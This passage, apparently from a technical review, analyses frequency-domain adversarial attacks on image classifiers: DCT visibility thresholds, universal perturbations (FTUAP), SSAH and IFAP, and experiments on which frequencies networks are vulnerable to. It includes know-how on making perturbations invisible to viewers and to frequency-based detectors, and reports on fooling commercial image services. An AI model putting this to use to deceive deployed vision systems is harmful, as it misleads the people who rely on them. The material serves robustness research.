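| u \ v | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 34.6 | 24.5 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 9.5 | 12.8 | 17.8 | 25.2 |
| **1** | 24.5 | 12.5 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 13.4 | 18.7 |
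| **2** | 8.4 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 9.5 | 12.0 | 15.8 | 21.4 |
| **3** | 7.8 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 10.3 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 19.9 | 26.2 |
| **4** | 9.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 16.0 | 20.3 | 25.8 | 33.2 |
| **5** | 12.8 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 15.5 | 20.3 | 26.1 | 33.3 | 42.4 |
| **6** | 17.8 | 13.4 | 15.8 | 19.9 | 25.8 | 33.3 | 42.6 | 54.2 |
| **7** | 25.2 | 18.7 | 21.4 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 42.4 | 54.2 | 68.8 |

Dividing a frequency's limit by a constant gives the amplitude it allows in grey levels. The constant is 4 where both indices are non-zero, about 5.66 where one is zero, and 8 at (0,0). The lowest limit, 6.32 at (1,3), allows about 1.6 grey levels, and the highest, 68.78 at (7,7), allows about 17. The smallest allowed amplitude is 1.4 levels at (0,3), where the limit is 7.81 but the divisor is larger. The flat pattern at (0,0) may shift a whole block by 4.3 levels.

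### How the limits change with viewing distance

These limits hold for one screen at one viewing distance. If the viewer moves from 60 cm to 30 cm, or enlarges the picture to twice its width, every frequency halves. The finest pattern, (7,7), drops from 20.4 to 10.2 cycles per degree, where it is much easier to see. Under the same formula, its limit falls from 68.8 to 12.7, or from 17 grey levels to about 3, so fine detail that is hidden at 60 cm can be obvious when someone zooms in.

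Researchers still often assume, without specifying a viewing distance, that people won't see high-frequency changes. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025), for example, tests models that describe images in words by changing only the images' middle and high frequencies, on the grounds that people often overlook high-frequency changes.

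Moving away has the opposite effect, because it makes slow patterns finer. At 120 cm, the limit for (0,1) falls from 24.5 to 8.4. Ahumada and colleagues made their curve flat below the most visible frequency and rising only above it, so that no new artefacts appear in compressed pictures as the viewer steps back. They acknowledge that a curve rising on both sides describes luminance vision more accurately. With a flat low end and otherwise the same constants, Deng and Karam's limit for (0,1) would be 7.7, less than a third of the 24.5 they allow.

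Screen brightness has less effect. Halving it leaves the limit at the most visible frequency unchanged in grey levels, because the threshold and the screen's range shrink in proportion. The same change raises the limit for (7,7) by about a third.

### Turning the matrix into a mask

Setting a limit to zero prevents the perturbation from using that coefficient. Deng and Karam exclude their low band by setting the ten limits with u + v ≤ 3 to zero. The first row of the matrix becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 9.5, 12.8, 17.8, 25.2, and the second begins 0, 0, 0, 6.3. The matrix then works as a frequency mask whose non-zero entries also limit how far each coefficient may move.

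Because the limits apply to coefficients, they are enforced by clipping each coefficient to its own range. There is no later pixel-budget step that could push energy back into the forbidden band, as happened in the earlier 2×2 example. Some energy can still leak into that band when the finished image is rounded to whole grey levels or clipped at black and white.

The table below converts the three bands to cycles per degree. The last column gives the root-mean-square pixel change that would result if every coefficient in the band were at its limit.

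| Band | Coefficients | Cycles per degree | Largest change allowed, grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (u + v from 0 to 3) | 10 | 0 to 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Middle (4 to 10) | 44 | 5.8 to 15.7 | 13.7 |
| High (11 to 14) | 10 | 16.1 to 20.4 | 17.9 |

The eye is most sensitive to a frequency of 5.4 cycles per degree, which lies close to the border between the low and middle bands. The middle band therefore includes some frequencies that people see well, which are tightly limited, and many others that are harder to see.

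### The universal-perturbation experiment

A universal perturbation is a single δ that makes a classifier mislabel most images. Its designer can calculate it once and add it to any image, but can't adapt it to each image's content, so it suits visibility limits that depend only on frequency.

Deng and Karam started from UAP, a 2017 method that works through a set of training images and accumulates the changes needed to push each one across the classifier's decision boundary. UAP clips the total change at each pixel to 10 grey levels. Their version, FTUAP, accumulates changes to DCT coefficients and clips the total for each coefficient to its limit in the matrix. It places the inverse DCT in front of the classifier as a fixed layer to obtain gradients for the coefficients.

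They calculated each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested it on all 50,000 validation images. The fooling rate is the percentage of images for which the predicted label changes. These are the rates when the perturbation targets the same network that it was calculated on:

| Perturbation | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
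| UAP, 10 levels per pixel | 84.8% | 86.6% | 84.2% | 77.0% | 69.4% | 55.1% |
| FTUAP, middle | 86.4% | 86.0% | 84.9% | 83.1% | 72.8% | 60.9% |
| FTUAP, middle and high | 90.1% | 90.3% | 91.7% | 90.2% | 82.3% | 71.3% |
| FTUAP, all frequencies | 93.5% | 94.5% | 93.6% | 92.7% | 85.8% | 82.7% |

On ResNet-50, the middle band alone did slightly better than UAP and much better than the low or high band alone. Adding the high band raised the rate to 91.7%, and then adding the low band raised it by only 1.9 points more. On Inception-v3, adding the low band made a bigger difference, raising the rate by 11.4 points.

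Excluding the low band often helped when Deng and Karam applied a perturbation to networks other than its source, the network it was computed on. They averaged each perturbation's fooling rate over five networks, including the source. For four of the five source networks, using only the middle and high bands gave a higher average than using all frequencies. With ResNet-152 as the source, the averages were 75.0% for the middle and high bands, 74.0% for all frequencies and 57.2% for UAP.

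The perturbations also looked different in each band. The low-frequency perturbation mostly produced patches of false colour, which were visible on the ground in the example photograph. The middle band added a texture of small spirals that showed up in close-ups, and the high band added a sparser but locally intense texture. The perturbation that used all frequencies was about as visible as UAP. Deng and Karam describe the one that combined the middle and high bands as nearly imperceptible, but they judged this from example pictures and did not test it with viewers.

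The false colours may appear because the model covers only luminance. Changing the red, green and blue channels separately also changes hue, and the eye doesn't lose sensitivity to gradual changes in hue as it does to gradual changes in luminance. Ahumada and colleagues added separate thresholds for colour. At low frequencies, their threshold for red–green changes is 0.36 times the luminance threshold, in the units of their model. Limits based on luminance alone therefore probably allow too much gradual colour change.

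### Why the low band did worse here

The low band was the most effective in the four-mask experiment, but here it is much less effective than the middle band. Different budgets explain much of this change. Sharma and colleagues gave every mask the same pixel budget, whereas Deng and Karam allow the low band less than a tenth of the total energy in the matrix, and the (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) coefficients account for most of that share.

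In a perturbation that could use all frequencies, many (0,0) and (0,3) coefficients were exactly at their limits, which suggests that the visibility limits kept the attack from using larger values. At higher frequencies, fewer coefficients reached their limits and more were close to zero. The low band can therefore be very effective per unit of energy but still be a poor choice when visibility limits its energy.

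The band sizes also affect the comparison between the middle and high bands, since the middle band has 44 coefficients and the high band only 10. But the high band is allowed larger total changes, so too small a budget is not the only reason for its weak result.

The comparison with UAP is less even. If every coefficient were at its limit, FTUAP would change pixels by 23.5 levels (root mean square), whereas UAP can never exceed 10. The perturbations don't reach this maximum, but FTUAP's higher fooling rates may come partly from larger changes. The argument for the method therefore depends on whether those changes are harder to see.

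*Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition* (Deng and Karam, 2020) later tested this more directly, on classifiers that identify materials and surfaces. It compared the visibility thresholds with one constant limit for all frequencies, chosen to give a similar fooling rate. With the visibility thresholds, the perturbations were less noticeable in the paper's examples, and the perturbed images generally scored closer to the originals on a similarity index designed for textures. This supports varying the limit by frequency, although the evidence again consists of example pictures and a computed score. In another comparison, the index gave a better score to a rival method's picture despite its obvious colour distortion.

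They also stopped doubling every threshold. Instead, the multiplier changes smoothly from one value at low frequencies to another at high ones, with the transition centred on 4 cycles per degree. For most networks on five of the six datasets, they largely excluded low frequencies by setting the low multiplier to 0 and the high one between 1.5 and 3. With 0 and 3, the limit for (0,0) falls from 34.6 to about 0.9 and the limit for (7,7) rises to 103.

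### Are low-frequency changes visible?

Sharma and colleagues could see their low-frequency perturbations at 16/255. Maiya and colleagues dispute the general claim that such changes are visible, and report that people can't perceive them on larger datasets, including ImageNet. Their experiments on these datasets used a budget of 4/255. Neither group tested viewers, so both claims are based on the researchers' own impressions of example images. The threshold model helps explain how both impressions could be right.

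Sharma and colleagues' main mask, with n = 128 of 299, reaches 0.212 cycles per pixel along one axis, which is 7.0 cycles per degree at 0.0303 degrees per pixel. The mask is "low" in DCT terms but includes the frequencies to which the eye is most sensitive, around 5.4 cycles per degree.

The two methods also differ in how strongly they change each coefficient. Suppose a perturbation changes all 64 pixels of a block by 16 levels, giving a squared length of 16,384. Sharma and colleagues' mask keeps the equivalent of about 12 coefficients per block. If the squared length is divided equally among them, each has a value of about 37. Deng and Karam's thresholds in that region range from 3.2 to 17.3 before doubling, so every coefficient exceeds its threshold, and the most visible one is almost 12 times its threshold.

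At 4 levels, the squared length is only 1,024. Maiya and colleagues' low band is also much wider, with 33 of the 64 coefficients, so dividing the energy equally gives each coefficient a magnitude of about 5.6. This exceeds 20 of the 33 thresholds, by a factor of 1.8 at most. A perturbation like this would be borderline on a plain grey background and could easily disappear in a photograph. The calculation is rough, because real attacks don't distribute energy equally and a sign step leaks some of it out of the band. But the difference between factors of 12 and 1.8 is large enough to explain the disagreement.

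A perturbation limited to a narrower mask can avoid the frequencies the eye is most sensitive to and still be visible. With 32 indices out of 299, the highest frequency along one axis is 1.7 cycles per degree, where the model's visibility threshold is an amplitude of about 3.5 grey levels, far below a budget of 16. Guo and colleagues called their low-frequency perturbations imperceptible. This is plausible, because the perturbations reached about 2 cycles per degree but changed pixels by only about 2 levels, and the model's threshold at that frequency is 2.2 levels.

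### Many patterns, and photographs in place of grey backgrounds

The thresholds come from experiments in which a viewer looks for one pattern at a time on a plain background. A perturbation adds many patterns at once to a photograph. Having many patterns makes the perturbation easier to see than the model predicts, while having a photograph as the background usually makes it harder.

Repeating a pattern makes it more visible. Ahumada and colleagues found that the visibility threshold falls with the fourth root of the number of blocks that contain the pattern, so 256 blocks reduce it to a quarter. With the 1993 constants and Deng and Karam's mid-grey background, the lowest threshold for a single block is an amplitude of about 2.2 cd/m². A 224 × 224 image has 784 blocks, which would lower the threshold to 0.41 cd/m² if the rule still holds for that many. Deng and Karam's doubled limit allows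 0.93 cd/m², which is invisible in one block but more than twice the threshold when the pattern fills the image. Errors at different frequencies also make each other more visible, and the matrix doesn't account for this.

Photographs, on the other hand, hide changes. Watson, in *Visually optimal DCT quantization matrices for individual images*, criticizes the use of one matrix for every picture because thresholds depend on what is already in each block. Brightness has a moderate effect: in a block twice as bright as average, thresholds are about 57% higher. Texture can have a much larger one. A pattern is hard to notice on top of a similar pattern of the same frequency and orientation, which vision researchers call contrast masking or texture masking. Watson's rule for the raised threshold m is

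m = max( t, |c|^w · t^(1−w) )

where t is the threshold on a plain background, c is the coefficient already in the image and w is typically about 0.7. For (1,3), t is 3.16. In a patch of clear sky, c is close to zero and the threshold stays at 3.16. In gravel or foliage with c = 100, it rises to about 35, or from 0.8 to 9 grey levels. This range, a factor of 11 within one coefficient, is about as wide as the range across the whole matrix.

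A universal perturbation can't exploit this, because it is the same in smooth areas such as sky and textured areas such as gravel. It has to stay within the limits for the smoothest areas or it will be visible there. The false colours in Deng and Karam's example show that a slowly varying pattern can stand out even when its coefficients are within the matrix's limits.

Attacks designed for one image can put their changes where texture hides them. *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks* (2018) weights each pixel's change by how noticeable it would be, with the highest weights where neighbouring pixels vary little. It limits the weighted sum instead of using a uniform limit. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, also concentrate changes in complex regions. In a user study, they found significant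 evidence that this hides the attack from people.

### A test with viewers

*Perception Improvement for Free* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) provides the most useful human evidence on frequency limits. They took three existing attacks with a uniform limit of 14 per pixel and made two versions of each. One allows larger changes to pixels in textured areas. The other changes the DCT coefficients of 8×8 blocks, scaling each step by a threshold that combines the eye's sensitivity to the frequency with masking by the block's content.

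They calculated the perturbations on one network and tested them on six others. They then adjusted the strength so that all versions of an attack had similar average success. Ten volunteers saw each altered picture beside the original for two seconds and rated it from 1 (very disturbing) to 5 (almost imperceptible distortion). Each volunteer rated 50 pictures per version.

| Attack | Uniform limit: success, rating | Pixel thresholds: success, rating | Frequency thresholds: success, rating |
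|---|---|---|---|
| Single step (FGSM) | 27.8%, 1.79 | 27.8%, 2.88 | 29.8%, 3.79 |
| Momentum | 38.6%, 2.12 | 38.8%, 3.17 | 39.5%, 3.80 |
| Momentum with randomly transformed inputs | 49.5%, 2.15 | 50.3%, 3.15 | 50.5%, 3.58 |

The frequency version gained 1.4 to 2 points on the five-point scale, more than the pixel version in every case. When Wang and colleagues instead weakened the uniform attacks until their computed quality score matched that of the frequency version, the frequency version's success rate was 10 to 13 percentage points higher.

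The improvement is large, but Wang and colleagues exaggerate when they describe the pictures as almost imperceptible. No version reached an average of 4 on their scale, where 4 means slight distortion and 5 means almost none.

Although the averages were equal, the results differed between networks. With randomly transformed inputs, frequency thresholds reduced the attack's success rate on ResNet-101, an ordinary network, from 64.2% to 53.0%, but increased it on one of the adversarially trained networks from 32.1% to 49.2%. An attacker who only wanted to fool undefended networks would therefore have given up some success for the better appearance.

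The test can't show how much of the gain comes from frequency alone, because the thresholds also adapt to each block's texture and the steps use the gradient's size, while the other versions use only its sign. Separating these effects would require viewers to compare a fixed matrix, like Deng and Karam's, with an image-specific one at the same success rate.

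## Hiding changes in fine detail or matching the image's own spectrum: SSAH and IFAP

Deng and Karam use the same matrix of limits for every photograph, but two other methods use no fixed matrix or mask. SSAH, from 2022, penalises changes to an image's low frequencies, and the optimisation determines how much they change. IFAP, from December 2025, gives the perturbation roughly the same mix of frequencies as the photograph.

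### SSAH's loss

SSAH is short for "semantic similarity attack on high-frequency components". Luo, Lin and colleagues at Shenzhen University introduced it in *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity*. Its loss has two parts, a term for fooling the network and the penalty.

The first part, which they call SSA, works on features, the numbers a classifier computes from an image before it chooses a label. Let s(a,b) be the cosine similarity between the features of two images, x the original, x′ the altered image, and z the image in the same batch whose features are least like those of x′. The attack minimises

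L_SSA = [ α · s(x′, x) − β · s(x′, z) ]₊

This makes x′ less like the original and more like z. The brackets [·]₊ set negative values to zero, so this part has no effect once x′ is far enough from x. The weights α = [s(x′, x) − m]₊ and β = [1 + m − s(x′, z)]₊, with m = 0.2 by default, give more weight to whichever similarity is further from its goal.

The full loss adds the penalty:

L = λ · ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₁ + L_SSA, with λ = 0.1

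Here φ(x) is the low-frequency part of the image, and the bars with the subscript 1 sum the absolute differences over all pixels. Luo and colleagues compute φ with a Haar wavelet instead of a DCT, but this makes little difference at the single level they use, because the Haar transform splits the image into 2×2 blocks and uses the same four patterns as the 2×2 DCT worked out earlier. φ replaces every pixel with the average of its 2×2 block.

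The earlier example perturbation of 4, −4, 4 and 4 has an average of 2, so its penalty is 4 × 2 = 8 before multiplying by λ. Raising all four pixels by 4 gives a penalty of 16, and a checkerboard of +4 and −4 gives a penalty of 0.

The boundary between "low" and "high" frequencies is gradual and centred on 0.25 cycles per pixel along each axis, or about 8 cycles per degree on Deng and Karam's screen. The penalty covers the block averages, which contain about three quarters of the energy of stripes at the most visible frequency, 5.4 cycles per degree.

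The penalty depends only on the perturbation, because subtracting φ(x) from φ(x′) cancels out the original image. A checkerboard therefore adds nothing to the penalty, whether it is placed in gravel or clear sky. Luo and colleagues show that perturbations concentrate at edges and in complex textures as the attack proceeds, but the penalty can't produce this on its own. A likely explanation is that the network's features respond most to fine changes in places that already contain fine detail.

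The loss also has no term that limits the size of high-frequency changes. They stay small because the first part of the loss has no effect once it reaches zero.

### How well the penalty worked

The main comparison used an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with full access to its gradients. The distances in the paper must be squared lengths, because the momentum attack's value is 91.78, while its 8/255 budget allows a length of at most about 12. Dividing the low-frequency figure by the total therefore gives the share of energy in the low band. The table also converts the totals to root-mean-square (RMS) pixel changes, assuming the usual 224 × 224 images.

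| Attack | Success | RMS change, grey levels | Energy in the low band | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.98% | 4.9 | 32% | 45.5 |
| Momentum | 99.98% | 6.3 | 43% | 101.9 |
| AdvDrop, which removes image detail | 99.76% | 2.5 | 38% | 11.3 |
| PerC-AL, which minimises perceived colour change | 98.78% | 1.4 | 37% | 11.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.27% | 0.8 | 44% | 12.1 |
| SSA, without the penalty | 98.56% | 1.0 | 45% | 4.6 |
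| SSAH | 98.01% | 0.9 | 3% | 3.9 |

The penalty cut the low band's share from 45% to 3% and lowered the attack's success rate by about half a percentage point. It had much less effect on FID, which was already 4.6 without the penalty. Most of SSAH's advantage in FID over the older attacks therefore comes from attacking features, not from choosing frequencies.

The comparison with those attacks is also uneven. PGD and the momentum attack may use their whole budget and don't try to make the change smaller. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, Luo and colleagues set the confidence margin κ to 40, whereas *DASH* gives 0 as the usual value. The higher setting makes the attack continue until the wrong label leads by a wide margin, so it probably made the perturbations larger than they needed to be.

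Luo and colleagues didn't test the images on human viewers. They describe the Carlini–Wagner changes as easy to see on smooth backgrounds, but their illustration magnifies the changes 25 times. On a measure of perceived colour difference, where lower is better, SSAH scored 124, between PerC-AL at 91 and Carlini–Wagner at 153. The average change was less than one grey level, and at that size many mixes of frequencies would be hard to see, so these results are weak evidence of how much the high band helps hide larger changes.

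### When the penalty gives way

A penalty discourages low-frequency changes without forbidding them, so an attack can still use more of them when its task is harder. When Luo and colleagues required the attacked image's features to match those of a chosen image, the low band's share on ImageNet rose from 3% to 14%. In the ordinary untargeted attack, the share was about 12% on CIFAR-10 and 29% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small images with 100 classes.

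Increasing λ enforces the preference more strictly, but it can weaken the attack. On CIFAR-10 with m = 0.4, the success rate fell from 82% to 61% as λ rose from 0 to 1. With m at 0.2 or below, the success rate depended much less on λ.

SSAH also had little effect on one of the two adversarially trained networks in the paper. It reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained with a method called TRADES from 84.9% to about 79%. The accuracy of the other network, trained with FSAT, fell from 90.0% to 60.4%. The TRADES result fits Sharma and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial training protects mainly against changes outside the low band.

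SSAH fooled three commercial image-recognition services with 19% to 38% of 200 images, compared with 14% to 28% for Carlini–Wagner. These tests, like those on defended networks, allowed changes of up to 8 grey levels. The ImageNet images scored for appearance changed by at most two or three levels, so the paper doesn't show that the images that fooled the services were equally hard to tell from the originals.

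The known target networks were all convolutional. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, are more sensitive to low and middle frequencies, so SSAH could be less effective against them.

Luo and colleagues tested SSAH against only one image-processing operation, a reduction in the number of brightness levels, which it survived on CIFAR-10. They did not test JPEG compression, which is a more serious threat to fine detail. According to *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), compression at quality 50 preserves only 15–20% of the magnitude of the highest-frequency coefficients.

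### IFAP's envelope

Yoshida and Okuda published IFAP (Input-Frequency Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation) in the journal *IEEE Access*. According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), the method creates a perturbation from the model's gradients, takes its DCT and reshapes it under an envelope derived from the input image's spectrum. The envelope covers all frequencies, so no band is excluded in advance.

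The university's outline includes no formula. A simple envelope of this kind, for illustration, would work as follows:

1. Take the DCT of the photograph and keep the size of each coefficient, ignoring its sign.
2. Average the sizes over neighbouring frequencies, or over all blocks in the picture, to get a smooth profile E(u,v).
3. Take the DCT of the gradient step and multiply each coefficient by E(u,v).
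4. Transform back and rescale the result to the allowed length.

As a formula, this is

shaped δ = c · IDCT( E ⊙ DCT(δ) )

where c sets the strength. An ordinary frequency mask is the special case in which E contains only zeros and ones and c is 1. Rescaling preserves the shape of the spectrum. Taking the sign of each pixel or clipping pixels to a budget afterwards would distort it, just as those operations cause leakage from a mask.

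The flat pattern at (0,0) needs separate treatment because its coefficient is usually far larger than any other, at about 1,024 in a mid-grey 8×8 block. Including it in the envelope would put nearly all the perturbation's energy into making whole blocks lighter or darker.

### The same energy under a mask and an envelope

Apart from the flat pattern, an 8×8 block has 63 DCT coefficients, which Deng and Karam divide into 9 low, 44 middle and 10 high frequencies. Suppose a gradient step has put equal energy into all 63, and the finished perturbation must have a squared length of 1,000, or about 4 grey levels per pixel.

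For simplicity, let all of an image's coefficients within a band have the same size. In a smooth image, the sizes are 20 in the low band, 2 in the middle band and 1 in the high band. In a textured image, they are 40, 20 and 10.

Each band's energy under the envelope is proportional to its number of coefficients times their squared size. For the smooth image, this gives 9 × 400 = 3,600 for the low band, 44 × 4 = 176 for the middle and 10 × 1 = 10 for the high. The second row below shows these values scaled to a total of 1,000. The size of each perturbation coefficient is in brackets.

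| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed middle mask, either image | 0 (0) | 1,000 (4.8) | 0 (0) |
| Envelope, smooth image | 951 (10.3) | 46 (1.0) | 3 (0.5) |
| Envelope, textured image | 436 (7.0) | 533 (3.5) | 30 (1.7) |

The mask treats both images the same way, but the envelope puts almost all the energy into the low band for the smooth image and just over half into the middle band for the textured one.

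On a plain grey background, changes that follow the smooth image's envelope would be more visible than the mask's. The envelope's largest coefficients are up to three times Deng and Karam's visibility thresholds, before doubling, whereas the mask's are at most 1.5 times. But the image's own low frequencies help hide the envelope's changes. When the image already has a coefficient of 20 at (1,2), Watson's masking rule raises the threshold there from 3.5 to about 12, which is enough to hide a change of 10.3. The image has almost no content in the middle band to hide the mask's changes, so the mask's most visible patterns remain above their thresholds.

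By this calculation, the envelope is better for the smooth image. For the textured image, both methods stay below the raised thresholds. The advantage depends on the perturbation being in the same place as the content that hides it. This example guaranteed that because it contained only one block.

### A matching spectrum can still be visible

Suppose that half of a photograph is blank sky and the other half is the textured material from the example. Averaging over all blocks shrinks the profile but keeps its shape, because the sky contributes almost nothing. If the perturbation has equal energy in every block, the last row of the table applies to the whole picture. In the textured half, a change of 7.0 at (1,2) is well below the raised threshold of about 19. In the sky, the threshold is still 3.5, so the same change is twice the size a viewer can notice.

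A perturbation that matches an image's spectrum exactly may still be easy to see. Flipping a photograph from left to right keeps the size of every coefficient in the DCT of the whole image and changes the sign of those with an odd horizontal index. A faint mirrored copy added to the original therefore has a perfectly matching spectrum. If the photograph has trees on the left and clear sky on the right, people may easily see the faint trees in the sky.

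The sizes of the coefficients record how much of each pattern an image contains, but the positions of its objects depend on how the patterns combine, including their signs. The Fourier transform similarly separates an image into amplitude and phase. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) describes phase as closely related to an image's specific content, whereas amplitude generally falls as frequency rises. An envelope made from coefficient sizes alone doesn't record where the smooth areas of a textured picture are, so it can't protect them from visible changes.

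Yoshida and Okuda use "spectral fidelity" to mean how closely the perturbation's spectrum follows the image's, and they measure it with a score called Freq_Cossim (frequency cosine similarity). If this is an ordinary cosine between the two sets of coefficient sizes, a score of 1 means the two sets are proportional. In the example, the envelope would then score 1 on both images, while the middle mask would score 0.22 on the smooth image and 0.73 on the textured one.

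Multiplying one of the profiles by a constant doesn't change their cosine, so making the perturbation ten times stronger would leave the score at 1. The mirrored copy would also score 1 at any strength. Freq_Cossim therefore can't replace a measure of visibility. It is also close to the quantity that IFAP's envelope controls, so a high score mainly confirms that the method worked as designed. The same applies to SSAH's low-frequency measure.

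A separate envelope for each block would solve much of the location problem, because the envelope for a blank block would allow almost no change. The method would then be close to the block-specific thresholds that Wang and colleagues tested with viewers.

### Guarantees of masks, penalties and envelopes

The three approaches leave different decisions to the optimiser.

| | What it guarantees | What the optimiser decides |
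|---|---|---|
| Hard mask | No energy outside the band, until clipping or rounding | How to divide energy within the band |
| Soft penalty | No fixed limit on any frequency | How much penalised change to accept |
| Envelope as a multiplier | The relative weighting of frequencies, but not an exact match | The gradient's spectrum, which the envelope then reshapes |
| Envelope as a cap | A maximum for each coefficient | How much of each allowance to use |

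Multiplying the gradient by an envelope produces an exact match only if the gradient's spectrum is flat, as in the example. If the gradient is already strongest at low frequencies, multiplying it by a natural image's spectrum increases the imbalance. A method could instead force every coefficient to the envelope's size, but the optimiser could then change only the signs.

A hard mask is the easiest of these to check, because any energy outside the band is an error. *Deep Image Destruction* (2021) applies a low-frequency corner mask like Guo and colleagues' at each step of an attack on image-to-image networks. *Adaptive frequency interference* (Mi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to produce a hard DCT mask for each image.

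### Reported results for IFAP

Yoshida and Okuda tested IFAP on images of house numbers, general objects, and textures such as terrain and fabric. Doshisha University reports that IFAP's images were significantly closer to the originals in structure and texture than those from existing methods, and that they still fooled a wide range of networks. The university's announcement doesn't mention a test with human viewers, and the size of the improvement is unclear because it gives no success rates, similarity scores or perturbation strengths.

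Images of terrain and fabric often have similar texture across the frame, which is the easiest case for an envelope based on the whole image. Photographs that combine detailed objects with plain backgrounds would be a harder test.

The university also reports that the perturbations resist JPEG compression and blurring better than those of other methods, and attributes this to how well the noise blends into the image's textures. A simpler explanation is that low frequencies dominate most photographs, so an envelope moves the perturbation towards the frequencies that compression and blurring preserve. An ordinary low-frequency mask might do equally well, and comparing the two at the same strength would show whether adapting to the image helps.

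Matching the spectrum is more directly useful against automatic detectors. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) computes the power spectrum of each colour channel (the energy at each frequency) and trains simple classifiers on it to recognise attacked images. *MANI-Pure* (2025) reports that the perturbations of common attacks have spectra that resemble those of clean images at low and middle frequencies but diverge at high ones. An envelope reduces that high-frequency excess, which should make attacks harder to detect this way, even when a person can see the change.

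## Which frequencies image models respond to: frequency-restricted attacks across datasets

SSAH and IFAP both try to place changes where a viewer won't notice them, but an attack works only if the changes also affect the model's output. Many researchers once assumed that changes to fine detail would do both, because they thought of adversarial perturbations as high-frequency noise. Maiya and colleagues tested this assumption in 2021 and found that it held for one dataset of small images but not for two others.

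### The belief in high-frequency noise

Adversarial perturbations are hard to see at the usual budgets, so many people concluded that they must consist of fine detail. Early defences seemed to confirm this, because blurring and JPEG compression both remove fine detail and had some initial success against attacks. In 2020, Haohan Wang and colleagues argued that convolutional networks are less robust because they exploit high-frequency content.

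Maiya and colleagues consider this evidence weak. A change can be invisible without being high-frequency, and most of the experiments used the tiny images of CIFAR-10. The filtering experiments also lack a control that removes the low frequencies and checks whether the attack still works. But low frequencies carry much of the information that identifies an object, so removing them harms the classifier even without an attack.

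Adversarial perturbations can seem high-frequency partly because they are compared with photographs, which have most of their energy at low frequencies. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that perturbations made for an ordinarily trained network spread their energy evenly across frequencies. Suppose a photograph has a length of 1,000 in its low band and 10 in its high band. A perturbation with a length of 10 in each band changes the low band by 1% and the high band by 100%. Removing the high band would still leave half of the perturbation's energy, which fits Yin and colleagues' warning not to expect JPEG compression to stop a worst-case attack.

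### Measuring sensitivity one frequency at a time

Maiya and colleagues measured the classifier's response to the perturbation δ without filtering the image. They calculated what they call the perturbation gradient, which is the gradient of the classifier's highest class score with respect to δ. The DCT of this gradient gives the rate at which the score changes as a small amount of each cosine pattern is added to δ. They averaged the result over the validation images during a PGD attack.

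A second test confined the attack to one of the 64 frequencies of an 8×8 block at a time and measured how many images the classifier still labelled correctly. Lower accuracy means the classifier is more vulnerable at that frequency. The confinement is imperfect because the sign step leaks some of the perturbation into other frequencies.

Both tests used a ResNet-18 network and three datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 images. The budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the other two.

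| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient strongest at high frequencies, where attacks also succeed most | Gradient moves towards low frequencies, where attacks now succeed most |
| TinyImageNet and ImageNet | Gradient already strongest at low to middle frequencies | Gradient concentrates further in the same range; attacks succeed less at every frequency, but the overall trend is unchanged |

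The single-frequency attacks are stronger evidence than the gradient maps because they measure lost accuracy. The published maps use histogram equalisation, which stretches small differences to make them visible, so they show which frequencies rank highest but not by how much. A stronger attack, confined to groups of four neighbouring frequencies, followed the same trends.

Sharma and colleagues' figures for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fit this result. Their attack did about 80% as much damage when restricted to the lowest-frequency quarter of the DCT coefficients as it did without a mask.

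Maiya and colleagues also trained networks against perturbations from a single band or frequency. On all three datasets, networks trained on low-frequency perturbations resisted them well. Gaps in training are therefore the more likely reason the ImageNet competition defences failed against low-frequency attacks, although these experiments used much smaller budgets than the competition's 16/255. Training on middle or high frequencies protected networks over a wider range of frequencies than training on low ones.

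Even on ImageNet, the network's robustness fell steeply when Maiya and colleagues gave the lower half of the spectrum 90% of the weight in adversarial training. They attribute this to neglect of frequencies 32 to 48, just above the halfway point. The vulnerable range on ImageNet therefore includes some of the frequencies they classify as "high".

### Training with most of the low frequencies missing

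In a separate experiment, Maiya and colleagues tested which frequencies a network needs to learn. They divided the 64 frequencies into four bands of 16 and trained each network on images with some of the coefficients in one band randomly removed. With four bands and nine removal rates, they trained 36 networks per dataset, then tested each one on complete images.

Removing 90% of the lowest band, frequencies 0 to 15, reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Removing nearly all of the highest band, frequencies 48 to 63, made little or no difference on TinyImageNet and ImageNet.

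The 2% figure does not mean that a network can recognise CIFAR-10 images without low frequencies, because on average 1.6 of the 16 coefficients remain at this removal rate. If the selection changes during training, the network is trained on every low frequency some of the time. On all three datasets, including CIFAR-10, high removal rates also did more harm in the lowest band than in the others. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network can therefore depend most on low frequencies for learning and still be easiest to attack at high ones, so the frequencies that carry useful information are a poor guide to where a perturbation will work best.

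### Dataset, image size or model

Maiya and colleagues conclude that adversarial perturbations are not inherently high- or low-frequency and that the vulnerable band depends on the dataset. They checked several other explanations, but the gradient maps showed the same differences between datasets with a VGG-16 network, and with a limit on the perturbation's overall length instead of on each pixel.

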